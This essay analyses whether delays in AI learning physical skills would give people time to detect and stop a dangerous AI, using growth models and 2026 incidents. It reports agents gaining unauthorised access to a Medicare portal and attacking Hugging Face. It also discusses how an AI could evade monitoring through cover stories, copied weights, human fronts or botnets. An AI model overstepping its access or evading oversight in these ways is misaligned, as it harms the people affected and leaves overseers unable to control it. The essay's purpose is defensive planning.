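| Build-up | None, for a single device: 4.3 years | 10 years: 14.3 years | 3.3 |
| Access | 1 month: 4.4 years | 5 years: 9.3 years | 2.1 |
| Thinking time per round | None: 5.3 years | 30 days: 6.9 years | 1.3 |

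Current cycle times are well recorded, but there is little evidence of how far a better learner could shorten them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, one of a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, assumes that advanced AI would cut most production cycles to a third of their current length, including the 90 days that an advanced chip spends in the plant. It leaves some waits unchanged, such as two weeks for precast concrete to cure and 30 to 60 days for the cell cultures that produce some drugs. The factor of three is a modelling choice that nobody has measured. It would cut the total for the 60-day process to about 3.1 years.

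The assumption about dependent rounds ranks second, but the evidence for it is worse. The theory of batched trials suggests that four or five rounds are often enough to choose among known options, and GPT-5 took six to improve its protein mixtures. Taylor's study of metal cutting lasted 26 years, partly because his team's discoveries made its earlier results obsolete. The difference may be due to how well people understood the problem at the start. Nobody has counted the rounds in a large sample of crafts, and most existing cases are tasks that researchers chose because they suited automation.

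On trials per round, robot fleets have shown that pooled practice works, but correlated results can mean that 10,000 machines provide only about as much information as 100 independent ones. The evidence on access is historical and points both ways. Rhode Island got its cotton machinery from one recruit within a year, while China's engineers are still working on the most advanced lithography machines. Governments have not been very good at blocking access to valuable technologies. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that England banned skilled workers and machines from leaving, but smugglers got both out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament then gave up.

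An AI might also find it hard to learn what people want in return for their help. A commenter on Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* distinguished what an AI can discover for itself from what it has to elicit from people. An AI could probably work out what resources go into a chair without asking a carpenter, but it would be much harder to work out from outside what pay somebody would accept for a job.

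All of this concerns one skill, but most projects need many. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project needs 100 skills, that the AI learns them all at the same time, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of taking 15 years. The chance that at least one of them holds up the project is 87 per cent. If the AI can buy, copy or design around nine in ten of the slow skills, the chance falls to 18 per cent. This helps explain how two people can agree about nearly every skill and still disagree about how long the project will take.

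### Robots that build robots

The published estimates of how fast AI could transform industry mostly concern *B*. They measure time from the point when AI can do the work, so they leave out most of the time it would take to learn how.

Davidson and Hadshar offer theirs as a rough research note and say that they are less confident in it than usual. They divide the expansion of industry into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs it. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and the AI watches and gives each of them advice as they go. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in output by multiplying three factors:

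- Workers become about twice as productive, since studies within firms find that the very best produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, since top firms are about that far ahead of the average.
- The number of manual workers about doubles, as people who have lost office jobs take up physical work.

That makes twelve, which they round to about ten. They expect this stage to take a few years, depending on regulation and how readily people adapt.

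The first two factors assume much of what is in dispute about tacit knowledge. The first requires advice to make average workers about as good as the best. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to AI chatbots made no clear difference to whether beginners completed the core tasks, though the chatbots only answered questions that people thought to ask. The second requires AI to transfer the best firms' routines to other firms, and Szulanski's questionnaires suggest that companies struggle to transfer routines even between their own units. The two factors may also overlap, since a well-run firm makes its workers more productive. A refinery that already runs day and night can't produce ten times as much just because its staff have improved.

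In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the number of robots would initially take to double with today's physical technology. One method starts from the fact that American manufacturing in 2022 added value equal to about half its physical capital, so it could in principle have replicated itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

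The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average person would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. Davidson and Hadshar, who trust this method less than the first, lengthen the estimate to between one and two years because the robots would soon need new factories. They then halve it because AI would replace the expensive human planning that goes into making robots.

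Both methods give about a year, but they are not precise enough to distinguish one year from three. The note's main text gives "the order of a year", while its appendix says the first doublings would probably take a few years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar also start counting once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, so they assume the AI already has the somatic skill.

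After that they expect the doublings to speed up, because robots get cheaper to make as factories make more of them. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling. Thirty doublings would then take about six years, and the last fifteen would take 66 days in total. A single trial in the manufacturing case takes 60 days, so robot makers could hardly learn from experience at that pace unless their trials also became much shorter.

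Davidson and Hadshar base the limit of days or weeks, which they associate with a third stage of very small machines, partly on a comparison with animals. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. They admit that flies may be too simple a model for something that has to rebuild an economy. A fly also inherits a complete, tested set of instructions for making another fly. Its doubling time therefore shows how fast a finished design can copy itself, which bears on *B*, but not how many rounds an engineer would need to reach that design.

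### The economy as a table of purchases

Binder bases his estimate on official statistics instead of animals and robot prices. Every five years the US government surveys what each industry buys from every other, and it also records each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder uses these data to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and people reinvested all the output.

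An imaginary economy with only one product, machines that make machines, shows how the calculation works. Machines worth $100 produce $100 of output a year. Materials take $35 of it and replacing worn-out machines takes $5, which leaves $60 for new machines. The stock then grows continuously at a rate of 0.6 a year, so it doubles in

ln 2 / 0.6 ≈ 1.2 years

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* does the same for 398 industries at once. It finds the mix that lets them all grow at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. With plants running as intensively as in a national emergency, and allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, the doubling time is again about 1.2 years. If every plant ran every hour of the week, it would be nine months. Humanoid robots at $30,000 each add little to these times, because machinery, metals and buildings make up most of what the economy has to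 reproduce.

Today's economy does not have that mix, since it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* therefore models the transition, with living standards either held constant or allowed to rise. The time required again depends on which output is chosen as the end point. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but energy takes much longer, because power plants need a lot of capital and already use a large share of the economy's stock. If people save half of what the economy produces and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. With a savings rate of 30 per cent and a one-year delay, the first doubling still takes less than seven years.

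*Part 3* asks how much faster a machine economy could grow with methods that suit machines better, and arrives at doublings of four to eight months. It also has a simple formula for what delays do at such speeds. If an economy would grow at a rate *a* without any delay, and new capital takes *L* years to come into use, it actually grows at the rate *g* that satisfies

*g* × e^(*gL*) = *a*

With an illustrative *a* of 0.8 and no construction delay, this economy doubles in about ten months, and making its factories ten times as efficient would cut that to about one month. With a two-year construction delay, it doubles in 1.8 years, and the same tenfold improvement cuts that only to about eight months. Once most of the time is spent waiting, even a large gain in efficiency has a limited effect, as with cycle time in the delay formula.

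Binder's estimate is more careful than most about buildings, ores and power plants, but it covers little about know-how. He assumes an AI that can do anything a skilled employee can, and a comment under *Part 1* adds that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete. The model includes learning in only one or two places. One is the time a new chip plant needs before most of its chips work. *Part 3* lists this among the physical limits that AI couldn't remove, although engineers spend part of that time finding out what is wrong.

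Averages can also hide a missing skill. A reader of *Part 1* suspected that the most advanced chips would be the bottleneck. The reply was sceptical because chips are a small part of all capital, but it acknowledged that the tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The firms that make lithography machines are the kind of case that a table of 398 industries would miss. They are a tiny share of the economy in dollars, but few people outside them know how to do their work.

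Some of the fastest results in *Part 3* depend on reviving old methods. Steel mills in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per ton of steel, which would suit an economy with cheap robots. The model therefore lets each of 97 goods be made with the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. But the tables list only what a mill bought, not how its crew ran it. Someone would have to relearn much of that knowledge, as with nuclear weapons.

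The series assumes a smaller gain from the know-how of well-run firms than Davidson and Hadshar do. *Part 3* notes that a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50 per cent more from its inputs than the average plant. It assumes better management could remove only about a third of that gap, and attributes the rest to prices, location and measurement error. Davidson and Hadshar assume a factor of three for firms, so the two estimates differ widely on the assumption most closely related to tacit knowledge.

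### The tasks that remain

Economists usually forecast much slower growth. In RAND's simulations for 2025 to 2045, the economy grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster if people embrace AI agents than if they limit AI to use as a tool. According to *Part 1*, forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. If so, the two groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about economics.

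Erdil and Besiroglu try to assess that disagreement by reviewing nine arguments against explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by at least 30 per cent a year. They give it about an even chance of happening by the end of this century. On production bottlenecks, they calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that falls on the Earth, and that built-up land could grow nearly a hundredfold. Slow investment is a more plausible obstacle. China has sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and has reached 15 per cent at times, so explosive growth would need twice the best rate on record. They still think such bottlenecks are unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

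They take more seriously the possibility that physical work will be slow to automate, and call it one of the more compelling objections. But they doubt that the whole transition could take longer than 30 to 40 years, mainly because estimates of how much more computation the hardest tasks need are too small to imply that. This argument is about the computation needed for training and has little bearing on *R* and *c*, because extra computation doesn't make a two-year trial end sooner.

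Their most useful calculation for practical skill concerns what happens when a share *f* of tasks resists automation. They suppose that AI does all the other tasks almost without limit, and that the economy moves its remaining workers and equipment to the tasks that are left. Output then rises by a factor of

*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

where *ρ* is a negative number that describes how badly a shortage in one task holds back the rest. The further *ρ* is below zero, the worse the hold-up. If a tenth of tasks remain and *ρ* is −1, output rises a hundredfold. If a quarter remain and *ρ* is −2, it rises eightfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could be too little for explosive growth.

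The formula assumes that everyone whom AI replaces can move to the remaining tasks. If they lack the skills for those tasks, the exponent becomes 1/*ρ*. The hundredfold gain then shrinks to tenfold, and the eightfold gain to twofold.

Binder's claim that production could grow 20-fold with people still doing one task in 20 describes the extreme case, in which every product needs every task in a fixed proportion. In that case, if no additional people could do the last task, output would not grow until another person or a machine had learned it.

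## Whether a delay of months would give people time to respond

A delay is useful to people only if they find out about the danger while it lasts and can still do something about it. The response window is the time between the first usable warning of a dangerous AI and the point after which people can no longer stop it. A warning is usable once somebody who looked at it would recognise it, even if nobody has looked yet. People then have to get through four steps:

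1. Noticing: somebody sees that something is wrong.
2. Attributing: somebody works out that an AI is behind it, and which one.
3. Deciding: the people with the authority to act agree on what to do.
4. Acting: they do it, and it takes effect.

Suppose an AI starts learning a skill on day 0, gives the first usable warning on day *v* and becomes impossible to stop on day *L*. People succeed only if

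noticing + attributing + deciding + acting ≤ *L* − *v*

For example, an AI might need 180 days to learn to run a factory and place its first suspicious order on day 120, which would leave people 60 days to respond. If the missing know-how were harder to acquire and learning took 360 days, an order on day 120 would leave them 240 days, but an order on day 300 would again leave them 60. A longer delay therefore doesn't always give people more time to respond. And if the AI could do its damage without the factory, *L* wouldn't depend on the learning.

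### How long each step took in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 show how fast companies and governments react when an AI does something they didn't intend. All three involved OpenAI's agents and took place on computers, so they are only indirect evidence about an AI learning a physical skill.

On 19 June, Australian time, an agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and texts that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The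 prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

The widely reported gap of 84 days counts from 18 June, the date in America at the time, but the gap is 83 days when measured in a single time zone. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, OpenAI found the access during a review it began partly because of the Hugging Face attack in July. Without that attack, finding it might have taken even longer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays that the company then waited about four weeks to tell anyone in Australia because it wanted to finish investigating. The government's systems had not detected anything.

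The response to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was much faster. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models. The pause lasted a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

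The third incident happened in a training run on 20 September. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the September incident, but the Associated Press linked it to events in the summer. If the Associated Press is right, OpenAI took much longer than five days to act.

| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | September incident |
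|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the incident | 19 June | 11 July | 20 September |
| Noticing | OpenAI, by 12 August | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 25 September |
| Attributing | OpenAI, from its own records | OpenAI, on 20 July | OpenAI, from its own records |
| Deciding and acting | Services Australia was fixing the weakness by 14 September | OpenAI began containing the agents on 20 July | OpenAI announced the pause by 25 September |
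| Days from start to action | 87 | 9 | 5 at most |

The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI traced it. If the damage had been irreversible, a nine-day response would have been too slow. An AI that was still learning to make something would give people more time, but it might also try harder to avoid leaving records.

It took most of the 87 days to notice the incident and tell the people affected, and OpenAI has since shortened both steps. It introduced live monitoring of models in training and a policy of notifying those affected immediately. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, OpenAI then alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits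 Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Changing the law takes longer. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government will create an AI safety regulator. But the review only asks officials to consider a deadline for reporting incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets neither a rule nor a start date. Legislation may follow in 2027.

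The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, more than five years after proposing the Act. That is about as long as the whole delay in the invented manufacturing case. But two of the five years were a deliberate transition period, and nobody was treating the Act as an emergency measure.

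### Why months could be enough

An AI that has to learn by physical trials needs a site, equipment and materials, and it usually needs people to sell, deliver and install them. Any of these people, or the experts it tries to recruit, can report it, and slow trials give them more opportunities to do so. Suppose each round of trials carries an independent 10 per cent chance that somebody recognises something is wrong. The chance that somebody has noticed is then 41 per cent after five rounds and 65 per cent after ten. A discovery after the fifth round would leave 900 days of trials in the manufacturing case, which has 20 rounds of 60 days, but five days in the chemistry case, where ten rounds take ten days. These chances may be too high, because a cover story that satisfies the first supplier will probably satisfy the next one too.

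Once people know which AI to stop, they can act quickly. OpenAI took at most a few days to act in September, if that month's incident was the trigger. Governments can also act quickly when they already have the powers they need. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls. But that dispute was about who could have access to the models, and the suspension was easy to enforce because Anthropic cooperated. An AI that had copied its weights to computers outside the company's control would be much harder to stop.

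Kraus thinks people would notice more than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. In their book's story, an AI starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI was responsible. Kraus finds this implausible in a world that has already seen AI cause visible trouble. He also suggests having cheap, fast models read everything a more capable AI writes, including its emails, so it can't plan in secret. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online supplement that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says assessing that claim would need a book of its own.

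The summer of 2026 was a small test of this claim. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said that the industry should set a more careful pace. But President Trump rejected the idea, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The shock changed opinions inside the industry within weeks, but the two governments agreed only to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, later in September.

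### Why months could be too few

Much of the learning could look like ordinary business. An AI that a firm employs to improve a chemical process has good reasons to order materials, run trials and question the engineers, and it might learn to make something dangerous by doing so. Suppose 10,000 plants each use one such AI, and one of these AIs is preparing to do harm. A monitoring program that catches 99 per cent of dangerous AIs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. Ten teams of investigators, each taking a week per alarm, would need about ten weeks to check them all. They could work faster if the plants kept good records, but people would have to decide in advance what to record.

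A more serious problem is that companies may hand over the know-how long before there is any conflict:

1. Firms will put AI to work in factories and laboratories because it is profitable.
2. The AI will learn their unwritten skills there, from recordings, corrections and its own practice.
3. Its developer will use what it learned to train later versions and copy them to other sites.
4. Therefore, if an AI later turns against people, it may already have the skills it needs.

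In that case tacit knowledge might have delayed the AI for years, but the delay would end before the first warning, so people would have no more time to respond than if tacit knowledge had never been a barrier. The second and third premises are the weakest. Today's robots lose part of a skill when they move to an unfamiliar machine, and a firm may refuse to let a developer train on its records. An AI that had learned to pack telephones would also know little about running a refinery. But the argument only requires the AI to learn enough to stop needing the people who could refuse to help it.

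Reed draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same dependence on deployment, because organisations that hold the data can set conditions. He thinks this applies especially to Europe, which has a long record of science and industry but little chance of building a superintelligence itself. He also thinks policymakers may be wrong to concentrate on what AI companies do internally. In his view, the important learning would happen in the economy, where regulators could require records of what an AI learned or forbid the transfer of some skills to later versions.

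This leverage is weaker if the developer needs only one seller. If 100 refineries have much the same know-how and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of refusing to share it, the chance that all of them refuse is only 0.6 per cent. A regulator can bind all 100 at once, but only where it has jurisdiction and only if the rule takes effect before the developer gets the data. Once a network has learned a skill, its developer can keep copies, so nobody can take the skill back by ending the contract.

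### Rivalry, and routes that need no workshop

Competition makes it harder to decide to stop. Axios compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Anthropic has made a similar argument against pausing alone, saying that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another (Quartz, 2026).

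OpenAI's pauses show that companies sometimes pause unilaterally. But those pauses came after the company's own agents had embarrassed it, and the August one lasted only just over two weeks. A pause of many months would cost much more, and the evidence that it was needed might be less clear. An engineer's report of some odd purchases would be easier to dismiss than an attack that another company had already made public.

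Some ways of gaining power also need very little physical craft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This is his guess, and he runs a company that competes with OpenAI, but building a botnet doesn't require anyone to machine an electrode. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). If that is even roughly right, a delay of months in learning workshop skills would help little against an attack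 on computers.

An AI could also hire people with money it earned or stole, or persuade them to act for it. It would then need only their cooperation and wouldn't have to learn their craft skills itself. People would still have some power, because as long as power stations, chip factories and repairs depend on human know-how, an AI that destroyed or alienated its workers would lose its own means of support. But workers could use that power only if they knew whom they were working for and enough of them refused at the same time. A turbine operator has little reason to stop if the orders come from the usual manager and the pay arrives on time.

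### How much time people would need

Whether a delay of months is long enough depends on what people want to do with it. A few months could be plenty of time to find one dangerous AI and switch it off. People would need much longer to learn how to build AI that reliably does what they intend, which researchers call alignment.

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down for this second purpose. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He argues that current models can act on their own and sometimes deceive people, so researchers can now study the dangers. His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with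 nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and then governments would seek a global agreement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, Amodei proposed turning some of this into law, and again rejected a full pause. One proposal was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He welcomed the waiting period but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thought such a slowdown would probably also need an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

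Lifland estimates that a pause can save little time. His group modeled a waiting period that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in an AI model, which he calls generous.

| Measure | Median delay to the full automation of AI research | Median delay to the automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
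| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, postponing one large training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low, and says the estimates for the waiting period are very uncertain. If those estimates are roughly right, a few months of missing know-how would delay an AI's physical projects for about as long as the proposed law would delay its progress in office work. A delay of that size would be worth having, but it falls well short of the year or two that Amodei wants, and even further short of Lifland's many years.

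### What would have to be ready beforehand

People don't think or negotiate faster when technology advances faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by imagining the last century's history at ten times the speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help leaders decide faster, but they would then have to trust an AI's advice about whether to stop an AI. A delay of months is therefore useful only if people have done most of the thinking and negotiating before it begins.

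To notice a problem in time, companies would need to monitor their models as they work, instead of searching the records two months later. Firms that let AI run physical trials could record what it buys, whom it contacts and which experiments it plans, and keep copies that the AI can't alter. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check that somebody reads these records. Warnings also have to reach a person. Services Australia had a round-the-clock cybersecurity centre, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

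An order or experiment is easier to trace to a particular AI if every agent has to identify itself to suppliers and laboratories. This rule wouldn't stop an AI that used a person as a front, so suppliers of the most dangerous materials would still have to check who their customers were. Investigators from different companies would also need a way to compare records without first negotiating a contract.

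People could agree on a rule for stopping an AI before a crisis begins. For instance, a company and its regulator could agree to halt an AI's physical work for 14 days if it tries to acquire certain equipment without explanation, so that people can investigate. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the release and internal use of a model under a well-defined procedure. Lifland supports giving them that power but expects bitter disputes about when to use it, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. With an automatic temporary stop, those disputes would take place after the AI had stopped working.

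Finally, somebody has to be able to switch the AI off and accept the consequences. If an AI runs a refinery and the former operators have retired, switching it off may mean shutting down the refinery. Organisations keep their know-how mostly by using it, so they would depend more on the AI each year it did the work. The AI would then have the tacit knowledge, and people would need months to learn the job. A firm could prevent this by having its staff run the plant without the AI for, say, one week every two months, but it would have to pay to maintain skills it hoped not to need.
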